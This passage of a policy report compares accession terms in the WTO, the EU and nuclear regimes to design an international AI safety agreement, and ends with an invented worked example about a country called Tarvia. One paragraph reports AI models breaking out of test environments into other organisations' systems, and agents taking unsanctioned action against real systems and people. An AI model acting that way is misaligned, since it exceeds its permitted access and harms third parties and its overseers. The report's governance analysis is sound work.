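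The Commission began the first procedure against Poland in December 2017, and the European Parliament began it against Hungary in September 2018. Each government promised to veto any finding against the other, which protected both from the sanction. The other members never put even the declaration of risk to a vote. The drafters of Article 7 had apparently expected to deal with only one offending government at a time.

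#### Withholding money

Suspending funds was easier because it did not require unanimity. A regulation in force since January 2021 lets a qualified majority of members suspend EU funds when breaches of the rule of law threaten the EU's budget. In December 2022, members suspended €6.3 billion for Hungary, less than the €7.5 billion the Commission had proposed. The EU held back much larger sums under separate rules for its regional funds and pandemic recovery fund, which made payment depend on judicial reforms.

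Hungary responded by passing laws, and in 2023 it gave more power to a council of judges that oversees the courts' administration. That December the Commission released about €10 billion, the day before a summit at which Orbán was threatening to block the opening of membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission denied any connection, but the European Parliament did not believe the denial and took the Commission to court. Whatever the motive, the timing gave other governments reason to think they could recover withheld funds by threatening to veto an unrelated decision. At the end of 2025 the EU was still withholding well over €10 billion from Hungary.

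Poland's government replaced a disciplinary body for judges that the Court of Justice had ruled against, but the change did not meet the conditions for receiving the recovery money. The situation changed when the ruling party, Law and Justice, lost the October 2023 election. In February 2024 the Commission cleared the way for Poland to receive up to €137 billion, largely because of the new government's plans, and it ended the Article 7 procedure in May. The withheld money may have turned some voters against Law and Justice, but so did abortion, inflation and the party's eight years in office.

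The new government couldn't undo the changes to the courts by itself. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, blocked its main judicial laws, and Karol Nawrocki, whom the party backed, succeeded him in August 2025. At the end of that year, more than 2,000 judges appointed through the disputed council were still in their posts. This is Sedelmeier's lock-in of failure, on a much larger scale than in the case of an equality office. The EU had also given up its best means of pressing the president by releasing Poland's money before the reforms.

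In a 2024 report on the EU's financial safeguards, the European Court of Auditors called the regulation an improvement but warned that political considerations could affect decisions to impose or lift measures, and that a member could satisfy the conditions on paper without changing its practice. The auditors had criticised EU aid to the western Balkans on similar grounds two years earlier.

### The safeguards for Montenegro

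Because of Hungary, Montenegro's accession treaty will probably be stricter than any before it. Enlargement Commissioner Marta Kos told the European Parliament that the lesson of 2004 was to have safeguards that make new members "stick to the rules", according to N1's *EU begins work on draft accession treaty for Montenegro*.

Croatia's accession treaty, the most recent, contained three safeguard clauses, on the economy, the internal market, and justice and home affairs. European Western Balkans' *New safeguard mechanisms* (2026) explains that the clauses were meant to handle difficulties as Croatia adjusted, and that members could suspend specific rights directly connected to a shortcoming. The clauses did not affect Croatia's voting rights.

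The proposals for Montenegro go further and changed several times during 2026. In June, five member states suggested temporarily limiting new members' voting rights, according to Dan's *Pet država EU u novom non pejperu predlažu ograničeno pravo glasa* (2026). In October, the Commission proposed a 15-year probation period, with suspension of voting rights as a possible penalty. On 28 October, Euronews' *EU begins talks on tougher safeguards for newcomers* (2026) reported that governments were divided over both ideas when they began discussing them.

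Ireland, which was chairing the members' meetings, proposed cutting the probation period for new members to ten years, with a possible five-year extension (Euronews, *EU countries weigh shorter probation period for newcomers*, 16 November 2026). Three days later, ambassadors broadly backed the ten years (Euronews, *EU moves towards 10-year probation period for new members*, 2026). The Commission also wanted to keep monitoring Montenegro after it joined, although some members doubted that this would add much (Euronews, *Commission wants to keep monitoring Montenegro after it joins the EU*, 25 November 2026).

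In the latest account, from 7 December, Oslobođenje's *EU uvodi strožije mehanizme zaštite, Crna Gora prva će ih osjetiti* (2026) describes the members as close to agreement on an Irish compromise, which ambassadors were due to discuss on 11 December.

| Question | Irish compromise, as of 7 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| How long does probation last? | Ten years. Members can add five by a qualified majority, but must decide in the last two years |
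| Who can suspend Montenegro's vote for the gravest breaches? | 20 member states, so any eight can block it |
| Who decides on penalties for lesser breaches? | An ordinary qualified majority |
| Does Montenegro vote on its own case? | No |
| Does monitoring continue after entry? | Mostly as the Commission proposed |
| When can Montenegro join Schengen? | After meeting extra criteria on courts and corruption, if all members agree |

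Members could also postpone entry, a year at a time, if there were a serious risk that Montenegro would not meet the conditions or if it violated the EU's basic values. This too would require the larger majority. The clause for Bulgaria and Romania allowed a delay of only one year.

The hardest argument was over whether penalties should need the Council's approval or take effect unless the Council blocked them. Under the Commission's October proposal, its recommendations would have taken effect unless a qualified majority of members rejected them, so a divided or distracted Council would have let the penalty through. France and the Netherlands wanted decisions to be easy. Italy, leading a group of states friendly to the western Balkans, wanted to require unanimity to suspend a member's voting rights. The requirement of 20 states is a compromise between these positions.

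A hypothetical example shows why the voting rule matters so much. Suppose a government values capturing the courts at 5 and keeping its EU vote at 20. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that the other members will suspend its vote, its expected loss is 6, so it leaves the courts alone. At 5%, the expected loss is only 1, so it goes ahead. A government could bring that chance close to zero with one loyal ally under Article 7, but would need eight under the Irish compromise.

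#### How the terms would have worked before

If these rules had applied to Hungary, which joined the EU in May 2004, its ten-year probation would have covered the first four years of Orbán's government, which took office in May 2010. Other members would have had a legal means to act while Hungary was replacing its judges. They might not have used it, because Fidesz belonged to the largest party group in the European Parliament until 2021 and had powerful allies in other EU governments.

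The ten-year period would not have covered Poland's case, because it would have ended in May 2014, eighteen months before Law and Justice took office. Members could have extended it only by deciding between 2012 and 2014, when Poland had a pro-European government and no member had a reason to extend it. The Commission's 15 years would have covered both countries. Two cases can't establish the right length, but they suggest that deciding on an extension in years nine and ten is a poor way to guard against a government elected later.

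#### Second-class membership

Kos says that a country that follows the rules will not notice the safeguards. Montenegro's government has publicly taken a similar position. Its European affairs minister, Maida Gorčević, called the safeguards a lesson from past enlargements and not an expression of distrust, according to EUpravo zato's *Marta Kos sees Montenegro as first in line for enlargement*. But the government has little choice. Euronews' *EU candidates will not have a say on anti-Orbán safeguards* (2026) reported that members have told Montenegro this part of the treaty is not negotiable.

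The objection is that the terms create two kinds of member. BiEPAG's *Fair Safeguards for Montenegro's EU Accession Treaty* (2026) accepts that existing members need assurance that reforms will last, but argues that safeguards should reinforce the reforms without creating a prolonged second tier of membership. If the government of Montenegro, a country of a little over 600,000 people, captured the courts, 20 states could take away its vote. A founding member that did the same would still be under Article 7, where a single ally can block that penalty. Qin made this complaint about China's terms in the WTO, and it is stronger here because the existing members set the bad example.

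But the safeguards also benefit the newcomer. Members who know they can act later may admit a country sooner, and a doubtful parliament may ratify a treaty it would otherwise reject. For a candidate that has waited since 2003, ten years of membership under safeguards is better than ten more years outside. The arrangement is worse for the EU as a whole if it uses the safeguards instead of fixing Article 7, which has already failed twice.

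*Safeguards and post-accession conditionality for Montenegro*, from the Brussels think tank EPC, suggests narrowing the gap by writing clear triggers, proportionate measures and an end date into the treaty, and by tying monitoring to the rule of law review and budget rules that already apply to all members. By contrast, the Schengen term in the Irish compromise leaves the reward to a unanimous vote, so one member could keep Montenegro out of Schengen for reasons unrelated to its courts, as Austria did with Bulgaria and Romania.

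### Technical rules and limits on power

The prediction that compliance falls after entry seems to hold for some kinds of rule and not others. A government that adopts a standard for product labels or waste water loses little by keeping it. If the government breaks the standard, companies and residents can complain, and a court it does not control can rule against it and eventually impose fines. A rule that protects judges or prosecutors limits the government's own power. The people who would normally enforce such a rule are the ones the government wants to replace, and once it has replaced them, there may be nobody left in the country to complain to.

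The division between technical and political rules has exceptions. Working-time law is technical, but Falkner and Treib found it widely ignored. The independence of Poland's Supreme Court was highly political, yet a quick order from an outside court restored its judges. It is also hard to separate the effect of a rule's subject from the effect of how the EU enforces it, because the political rules mostly had weaker enforcement, and better enforcement might have saved more of them.

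By analogy with the EU, a duty in an AI safety agreement to file incident reports in a set format should survive entry fairly well if trained staff handle it and someone outside the country can check the reports. A duty to keep the safety regulator independent of a government that owns the country's leading laboratory is more like the EU's rules on courts. A government under pressure to win an AI race would gain a lot by appointing a friendlier regulator, and could do so quickly. Members should therefore expect trouble with this duty even from a state that has filed every report on time. They could ask for the regulator's appointments and dismissals to take effect only after a short delay, so that an outside body has time to suspend them first.

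## Choosing which AI rules every member must share

An applicant's AI laws may differ from the members' on dozens of points, and most of those differences endanger nobody abroad. The designer must choose the core duties that every member has to meet, whatever its political or legal system, and decide how much freedom to allow on everything else. The experience of the WTO and the EU is less useful for this choice than for designing entry procedures, because AI safety differs from trade in ways that affect how strict the terms should be.

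### Four differences from trade

A breach of trade rules is usually reversible. Once China dropped its restrictions on rare earths, foreign buyers could order freely again. But if a developer loses control of a dangerous system, or thieves copy a model that helps them make a pathogen, a ruling three years later cannot repair the harm. This favours stricter entry terms, with proof before entry, but only for the duties that prevent such harm.

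A state also loses less by staying out of an AI safety agreement than by staying out of the WTO. Outsiders benefit from the lower risk that members' efforts produce, while their own laboratories can still endanger the members. That favours looser terms, even if members reserve chips and computing power for one another.

AI changes faster than governments negotiate. The average WTO accession takes more than twice as long as ChatGPT has existed. Suppose the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years, a model that once took 10^25 operations to train would take only about 1.2 × 10^23, and a duty limited to training runs above 10^25 would not cover it. This favours a quick accession procedure and looser terms on technical detail. However, a new member should have to accept later revisions of the technical rules, or its obligations will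 soon be obsolete.

Finally, the most important states may never apply. The United States and China would probably either found the agreement or stay out, and accession conditions bind neither founders nor outsiders. Founders could write strict terms for everyone else, but applicants would ask why they should do more than the countries with the most advanced laboratories. This favours terms no stricter than those the founders accept for themselves, which probably means looser ones. Drafters can put some pressure on founders by delaying the treaty's entry into force until named states have ratified it, but any of those states can then block the treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, names 44 such states and is still not in force because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

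Only the danger of irreversible harm argues for strictness, and it does so for a few duties, so the core should be short.

### Current rules in the EU, the United States and China

The EU's AI Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights across the EU market. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI grew largely out of its controls on online content. The US federal government relies on voluntary commitments, and some of the most detailed legal duties in the US come from a California law, SB 53.

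| Question | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers have duties? | Those that offer general-purpose models in the EU, with the heaviest duties above 10^25 training operations | In California, those that train models above 10^26 operations | Those that offer generative AI to the public in China |
| What must they do? | Test the model, reduce its systemic risks and secure it | Publish safety information; larger firms must also publish a safety framework and follow it | Pass a security assessment before launching a service that could influence public opinion |
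| Can officials examine the model? | Yes, the European Commission can demand documents and run its own evaluations | Federal testing has relied on companies' consent | Yes, officials can inspect and ask about training data and algorithms |
| What incidents must they report? | Serious incidents, "without undue delay" | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Cybersecurity incidents, within hours if they are major |
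| What are the penalties? | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and withdrawal from the market | Up to $1 million per violation | Suspension of the service, and penalties under other laws |

None of these laws gives officials an express power to stop a training run before the developer releases anything. The Commission can take a model off the EU market and Chinese regulators can block a public launch, but by then a company may already have trained a dangerous model and used it internally. China's government could probably stop a run informally, without a law. A core duty to have a published legal power to stop training runs would therefore require all three jurisdictions to change their laws, which makes it harder for an applicant whose rules differ to call the duty discriminatory.

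This gap matters because AI systems have already caused trouble before release. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed testing incidents of their own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Britain's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*).

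Incident-reporting rules also define incidents differently. According to a comparison of SB 53 with the AI Act cited by Schwab and colleagues, California's terms "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents" have no direct counterpart in the EU. Neither law requires developers to report near misses, or to add up related incidents that are individually too small to report. A company could obey both laws and still report different events to the two governments, so requiring every member to make developers report incidents would achieve little unless members also agreed on what counts as one.

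### The White House accord and the Manchester Compact

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). According to Mascellino, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and have an internal team check that the controls work. An external auditor then assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding.

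The companies later agreed that by 31 December 2026 each would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

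Viet Nam passed a law on independent unions that nobody has yet been able to use. The accord could do the opposite and produce real audits that no law requires. If an AI agreement required a statute, the United States would fail even if every audit was excellent. If members accepted the accord instead, they would be relying on a promise that any of the six companies could abandon. The auditors also report to the company's own board, so other governments might never hear of a serious finding. To count the accord towards compliance, members would need at least a completion date for each audit and a duty to pass serious findings to a government. According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

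Britain has proposed that governments make commitments of this sort to one another. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI, and Britain will pursue it during its 2027 G20 presidency. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

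The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so the compact could involve the states that no accession process can reach. So far, the compact lists subjects but sets no entry conditions. "Human oversight" could mean a tested procedure for shutting down a model or a sentence in a company's code of ethics. Britain has no dedicated AI law, and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first. Britain can therefore write its law to fit the compact, but it will be asking others for rules that it has not yet adopted.

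### Applicants without a frontier developer

Most applicants would have no company able to train a frontier model. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty such jurisdictions that still matter as markets or regulators, including the EU, Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria. They recorded provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibited uses or capabilities, and incident reporting. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of all provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

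The institutions have a similar weakness. Four in five of the bodies responsible had mandates older than general-purpose AI, and almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on its findings. The EU is one of the twenty and has an unusually detailed AI law, so the binding share for the other nineteen is probably below 22%.

The Beijing-based World Internet Conference reached a compatible result in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report with both Chinese and foreign contributors. Most of the 24 countries it covered had relatively well-prepared institutions, but fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

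A typical applicant would therefore have a strategy document and a ministry, but few powers. It could not license a developer in California, but it could register large data centres on its territory, require their operators to identify customers, and empower an office to demand incident reports. These changes are modest, and Schwab and colleagues argue that states can close such domestic gaps before they agree on which AI capabilities to prohibit. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on model providers in the sample, so a country's income is a poor guide to its willingness to regulate.

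However, members should not infer too much from these states' compliance. A country with no frontier laboratory gives up almost nothing by promising to stop dangerous training runs. The promise becomes valuable if a company later moves there to escape stricter rules elsewhere.

### Certifying jurisdictions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states and leave national regulators to deal with companies. The organization would check whether each state had adopted minimum standards and could reliably enforce them. Aviation already works somewhat like this. The UN's aviation agency audits governments, and the United States can bar a country's airlines if its government falls short of international safety standards.

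Trade restrictions would give states an incentive to get certified. Suppose a company in an uncertified country trains a model, and a carmaker elsewhere uses it to design brakes. Certified states would refuse to import the cars. They could also refuse to sell advanced chips to the uncertified country. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring states to write both restrictions into their own laws before they can be certified. Enforcing a treaty normally takes political effort, and each government hopes that another will make it. Under this proposal, the restrictions would apply by default, and governments would have to make an effort to avoid using them.

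In the version they sketch, a state would have to set up three kinds of licence at home:

- **Models.** Before training a model with more than about 10^24 operations, a developer would give the regulator details of its data, hardware and plans, and the developer or a third party would assess the risks. The regulator would also control access to the finished model.
- **Companies.** A firm that trains large models would have to show that its systems are secure and that it has followed the rules in the past.
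- **Data centres.** Operators with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would account for them, and refuse to serve unlicensed firms or projects.

The state could still choose its own legal method of meeting the standards. Its own regulator would supervise its companies, which would reduce the risk that foreigners learn the companies' secrets. A small state could ask the international organisation to monitor its firms instead. Military and intelligence AI would stay outside the system, and the licences would not depend on a state's rules on speech or copyright.

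Certification has an advantage over ordinary accession, because an organisation can withdraw a certificate when a state stops enforcing its laws, whereas the EU cannot expel Hungary. The proposal also borrows from the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and assesses whether a country's rules achieve results as well as whether they exist. Certification would therefore test whether a state applies its rules and keeps applying them, provided the auditors were competent and the members acted on their findings.

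The military exemption is a serious weakness with a divergent state, because a government that directs its developers could move its most dangerous project into the defence ministry and keep its certificate. Customs officers would also struggle to tell which model had helped to design a set of brakes, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical products. They also warn that if a few key markets left the stronger version of the scheme, a cascade of exits could follow. The trade threat would probably work well against a mid-sized exporter but poorly against the United States or China.

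### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and combines elements of them into a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The treaty's main duties begin when a training run exceeds a set amount of computation. This threshold is only a filter, because models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, but the amount of computation does not measure how dangerous they are.

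A public AI safety institute would evaluate any model above the threshold at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. Accredited private auditors could examine the company's security and how it manages risk. If the institute found the model's risk unacceptable, the state would have to ensure that development paused. Cloud companies would identify their customers and report how much computing power they used, and inspectors could visit sites.

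A state would therefore need an institute with a legal right to look inside models, and a power to pause work at any laboratory. It could keep its own mix of public and private developers, use private firms for some audits, and regulate models below the threshold as it liked. Scholefield and colleagues would ideally have the treaty cover military AI too. This would close the loophole in the certification scheme, but few military powers would readily accept it. They also think the treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective, so its core rules have to suit those two before they suit any applicant.

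The compute threshold is hard to set. Some proposals would start regulating at 10^21 operations and others at 10^25, which is ten thousand times higher. A training run of 5 × 10^24 operations would need a licence under the figure Trager and colleagues suggest, but would fall below the thresholds in both the AI Act and SB 53. Scholefield and colleagues would let the safety institutes revise the figure, and they cite a suggestion that regulators do so as often as every couple of months. A parliament might accept a particular figure more readily than it would let foreign experts change it. The World Internet Conference report defines frontier AI by its capabilities instead of a fixed threshold, but a developer may not know those capabilities until training is well under way.

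The treaty outline is also unclear about inconclusive tests. Institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but states have to impose a pause only if an institute determines that it does. If an institute finds that a model might help someone make a biological weapon but can't tell how much, it can neither be convinced that the risk is acceptable nor determine that it is unacceptable. Such results will be common because evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, as Britain's institute has acknowledged. Since a mistake may be irreversible, the default should probably be a short pause while the developer produces more evidence, with a deadline so that officials can't use the pause to favour a rival firm.

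Independence is also a problem. The proposal gives an international network of institutes the authority to pause development, but leaves each state to enforce the pause. If the same government owns the laboratory and runs the institute that tests it, the institute would be judging its own employer. After the governments of Hungary and Poland weakened the independence of their courts, members would want institutes from other countries to be able to review the tests.

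### Sorting the duties

A duty belongs in the core if one member's failure to meet it could seriously harm the others and outsiders can check compliance. If other members care only about the result, each state can choose its own legal means. The table applies this test to the proposals and laws above.

| Core duty | What every member must be able to show | What each state can choose |
|---|---|---|
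| Stop a dangerous training run | A named official can order a halt within hours, including at a state-owned laboratory | A licence condition, a court order or a ministerial power |
| Give notice of serious incidents | Other members hear within days, including about near misses and incidents during testing | Which office collects reports, and the penalty for hiding one |
| Admit inspectors | Inspectors can reach large data centres and the relevant records | How the state protects commercial and military secrets during a visit |
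| Test models above the threshold | Someone outside the developer's control has examined the model | Public testers, private auditors or both |
| Accept revised thresholds | The new figure applies by a fixed date | Automatic adoption, a regulation or a fast vote in parliament |

The state may choose freely in the last column, but it must publish whatever it chooses. Otherwise members would have nothing to check, as in the Australian coal dispute, even if the state had privately ordered a laboratory to do something safe.

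Each state should keep its own rules on speech. China's 2023 measures require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", while the US Constitution sharply limits government control of speech. McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that a global accord limiting AI's capabilities could also limit what people can say and learn. The shared rules can reduce this conflict by covering only a few capabilities with severe effects across borders, such as giving detailed help with making a pathogen. Existing prohibitions offer few models for such a rule. In the sample studied by Schwab and colleagues, prohibitions on what people do with a system are nearly four times as common as prohibitions on what the system can do.

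Copyright is an easier case and can stay outside the core. If one country lets developers train on novels without paying, authors may lose money, but its neighbours are no less safe. Inspectors might need a record of a model's training data, but a state could provide that without changing who owns the novels. Privacy law, ownership of AI companies and help for displaced workers can also stay outside the core, although they matter and some members will want to add them.

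Rules on publishing model weights do not fit neatly into either the shared core or the set left to each state. Nobody can recall weights once others have copied them, which is a reason for a common rule. But many researchers and smaller companies rely on published models, and a general ban would drive away states that see these models as their best chance of catching up. The core could cover publication only where testers have found a dangerous capability, and each state could decide the other cases.

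### Political values and the detection of breaches

This core does not require elections, independent courts or a free press. An uncontrolled AI system would be as dangerous in a democracy as in a dictatorship, so the hazard alone does not justify a political test. Such a test would also exclude China and might drive other states towards WAICO. The EU's experience with Mečiar's Slovakia suggests that a political test would seldom change the governments it targeted.

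States with different politics may agree on more of the technical core than their public disputes suggest. The World Internet Conference report, whose contributors include Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and the University of Cambridge, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also supports setting capability thresholds in advance and keeping the option of shutdown. These ideas are close to those of Scholefield and colleagues, but the report does not represent any government's position, so it is weak evidence of what Beijing would sign.

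McBride and Thierer argue that the United States should avoid binding limits because countries cannot agree on what a "safe" or "fair" system is and illiberal states will not keep their promises. Requiring members to share only rules on halting, reporting and inspection avoids much of the dispute over values. It doesn't resolve the concern about cheating, and McBride and Thierer doubt that any state would give inspectors the deep access to models and data they would need.

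The risk of cheating is also the best reason to care about a member's political system. The EU's infringement cases and Mexico's factory cases both depended on people who were free to complain. Inspectors can count chips, but perhaps only a few engineers know that their company skipped a test or falsified the result. If disclosure counts as treason, the courts obey the government and no newspaper will print the story, those engineers will probably keep quiet. The other members would then learn very little from the absence of reported violations.

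An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose inspectors have a 40% chance of detecting a hidden breach, and there is a separate 50% chance that an insider reports it. The chance that members find out is:

1 − (0.6 × 0.5) = 70%

If fear cuts the chance of an insider's report to 5%, the total chance of detecting a breach falls to 43%. To get back to 70%, the inspectors would have to detect about 68% of breaches by themselves. Nobody knows the real figures, but members that leave political institutions out of the core rules will need to spend more on inspection in some states than in others.

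Free institutions are neither necessary nor sufficient for detection. Israel, a democracy, imprisoned Mordechai Vanunu for 18 years after he gave a British newspaper details of its nuclear weapons programme. Iran had no free press in 2002, when an exiled opposition group exposed its secret enrichment plant at Natanz. Members could therefore ask for protections narrower than a free press, such as a direct line to the agreement's secretariat, private interviews with laboratory staff and a ban on punishing anyone who uses them. These protections belong in the core because detection depends on them.

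A government that jails its critics might agree to protect staff who report breaches and then arrest an engineer who does so on some other charge. The agreement should therefore require more frequent inspections wherever staff cannot safely report a breach. To be fair to applicants, that rule would also have to cover a classified American project, whose staff could go to prison for talking to foreign inspectors.

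## Drafting an accession agreement for AI safety: a worked example

Tarvia, an invented country, wants to join an invented AI safety agreement. It holds 5% of the world's frontier computing power. The government partly owns the country's only frontier developer and appoints its chairman. Tarvia has no law on frontier AI, and its secrecy law makes it a crime to let foreign inspectors into a large data centre. All figures about Tarvia, and all the deadlines, quotas and thresholds in its terms, are illustrative. Real figures come with a named source.

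*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Tarvia's five per cent would be about a million. Epoch traced the owners of 15.7 million chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would identify many of the other owners but leave around a million chips unaccounted for, about as many as Tarvia admits to having.

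### Gaps to close before entry

Members first compare Tarvia's law and practice with the agreement's core duties. Before it joins, Tarvia can close each gap in its written rules and try out the main changes. Members can learn only from its conduct after it joins whether Tarvia keeps these duties when doing so hurts its developer.

| Gap (illustrative case) | Proof before entry |
|---|---|
| No official can stop a training run | A statute, and one real halt |
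| The secrecy law bars inspectors | An amendment, and a visit to a site members chose |
| Nobody has to report incidents | A law, its decrees, and an office that has handled a report |
| Staff who talk to foreigners face prison | An exemption, and a working private line |
| No record of chips | A declaration of every site with more than 1,000 AI chips |
| The developer tests its own models | A contract with an outside tester |
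| New thresholds need an act of parliament | A power to adopt them by regulation |

The terms do not require the government to sell its stake in the developer. State ownership makes a cover-up easier, but selling the shares would not give anyone the power to stop a training run. Members would pay for the incident office's first two years, because a ministry that has to find the money elsewhere may open an office with no staff.

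The target for provisional entry is nine months from application. An accession as slow as the WTO's average would outlast several generations of models.

### India's nuclear exemption

Tarvia's government would rather receive its chips first and change the secrecy law later. India made a roughly similar bargain over nuclear trade in 2008.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a club of governments that coordinate their nuclear exports. It normally requires a buyer without recognised nuclear-weapon status to accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities, meaning inspections and material accounts by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). India has nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it did not qualify. In September 2008, the group issued a statement that listed India's commitments and let members sell it nuclear fuel and equipment for civil facilities under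 safeguards (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2008).

| India's commitment | What happened |
|---|---|
| Continue its moratorium on nuclear tests | India has kept it |
| Separate civil from military facilities and put the civil ones under safeguards | India designated 14 of 22 power reactors, six of which were already under safeguards |
| Adhere to an additional protocol, which widens inspectors' rights, for its civil facilities | India ratified one that applies to no facilities |
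| Work towards a treaty ending production of nuclear material for weapons | There is no treaty, and India still produces the material |

The reactor figures and the verdict on the protocol come from *Nonproliferation Benefits of India Deal Remain Elusive* (Carlson, 2015). Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, called the protocol a "blatant dishonoring of a specific commitment", but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation welcomed its ratification as a step towards more intrusive inspections. India had committed to a type of document whose required contents were not specified, so it could comply in form only. India's Permanent Mission to the UN says the country will fully implement its safeguards agreement and protocol but recognises no duties beyond them.

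The test moratorium is the clearest success, but India may well have kept it without the exemption, since VCDNP (2026), a Vienna research centre, dates it from 1998, ten years earlier. The safeguards seem to work where they apply. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the IAEA concluded that the items it safeguarded in India stayed in peaceful use in 2024. But the International Panel on Fissile Materials lists a plutonium reactor and an enrichment plant in India that are outside safeguards.

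India received much of what it wanted. By Carlson's count, ten countries had brought nuclear cooperation agreements with it into force by 2015. Some benefits came slowly. India and Australia settled the arrangements for long-term uranium exports only in 2026, according to India's Press Information Bureau. India also complained when suppliers later tightened their rules on enrichment and reprocessing technology, and officials told The Hindu that the deal rested on "mutual commitments". Members can therefore lose credibility by narrowing a reward they have already granted.

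Before the exemption, some American lawmakers and European governments wanted India to ratify the nuclear test ban treaty and accept stronger safeguards. The Bush administration did not make its support conditional on these steps (Carnegie Endowment, 2016). Once the exemption was granted, the suppliers had less to offer. They can still offer India full membership of the group, but that requires consensus, and China and some European states have opposed it. *India's Quest for Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)*, a paper from an Indian think tank, argues that India's record is exemplary and should be enough.

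On balance, India kept the commitments that matched its existing policy and interpreted the ones about access narrowly. The United States had other reasons for the deal, including closer relations with India, so it may not have been disappointed with the result. If the main aim of an AI agreement is inspection, its members should name the sites that inspectors can enter and withhold most of the chips until inspectors have been inside.

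### Provisional entry and reviews

Tarvia therefore joins provisionally and receives benefits in stages. The last column puts an invented value on what it gets each year.

| Stage (illustrative) | Evidence that members need | Benefits from then on | Yearly value to Tarvia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional entry | Everything in the "before entry" column above | Safety warnings, training for inspectors, a little rented computing power | 6 |
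| 6 months | Three site visits, one at 48 hours' notice; chip counts that match sellers' records | A quarter of its chip quota | 14 |
| 12 months | An outside audit of one large training run; private interviews with staff | Half of its quota and a vote on technical rules | 22 |
| 24 months | All these checks again, and no serious breach left unresolved | The full quota and a full vote | 30 |

The technical secretariat decides whether Tarvia has supplied the evidence, and members then have 30 days to release the benefit. They can refuse only by a two-thirds vote. If the inspectors are late, Tarvia still moves to the next stage on schedule. Without that rule, a member that disliked Tarvia could delay its chips by not sending inspectors.

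A serious incident may not happen in the first two years, so the secretariat can test the reporting office with a simulated accident. It tells two people at the developer about the accident, and the office passes if the report reaches other members within three days.

Probation ends at 24 months if Tarvia passes its tests. If it fails one, members can extend probation by six months at a time, up to a year in total, and must name the failed test. This probation is far shorter than the ten years under discussion for Montenegro in the EU, but it controls only the staged benefits. Inspections and annual reviews continue for every member, because a government elected in year five may oppose the agreement its predecessor signed.

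#### When AI capabilities change

A threshold that catches dangerous training runs when Tarvia joins may miss them by the last review, so the terms let a two-thirds majority revise numbers and test methods, with changes taking effect 90 days later. Any new kind of duty, such as a ban on a field of research, requires Tarvia's consent, because Tarvia would otherwise be agreeing in advance to duties it could not foresee.

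The emergency terms are based on the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which lets the head of the technical body change a threshold at once if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the governing council approves it. Tarvia's terms require a two-thirds vote of the members instead of the council's approval.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with the authority to close its gaps quickly when governments become willing. The terms therefore let inspectors install new monitoring devices without a new treaty, once the secretariat has approved them.

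### Three clauses, drafted twice

#### Inspections

A weak draft might read:

> Tarvia shall provide appropriate access to relevant facilities, consistent with its national security.

Tarvia could amend its secrecy law to allow visits "with the minister's consent", then consent to visits at one showcase data centre and refuse them everywhere else. It could also stage the visit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment that accuses three men of smuggling servers to China and replacing them with non-working replicas, complete with serial-number stickers, for an inspection. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

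> Inspectors may enter any site with more than 1,000 AI chips within 48 hours of giving notice. They may choose 200 chips at random, check their serial numbers and run a test program on them. Tarvia may escort inspectors and cover equipment they do not need to see. Refusing entry for any reason is a breach.

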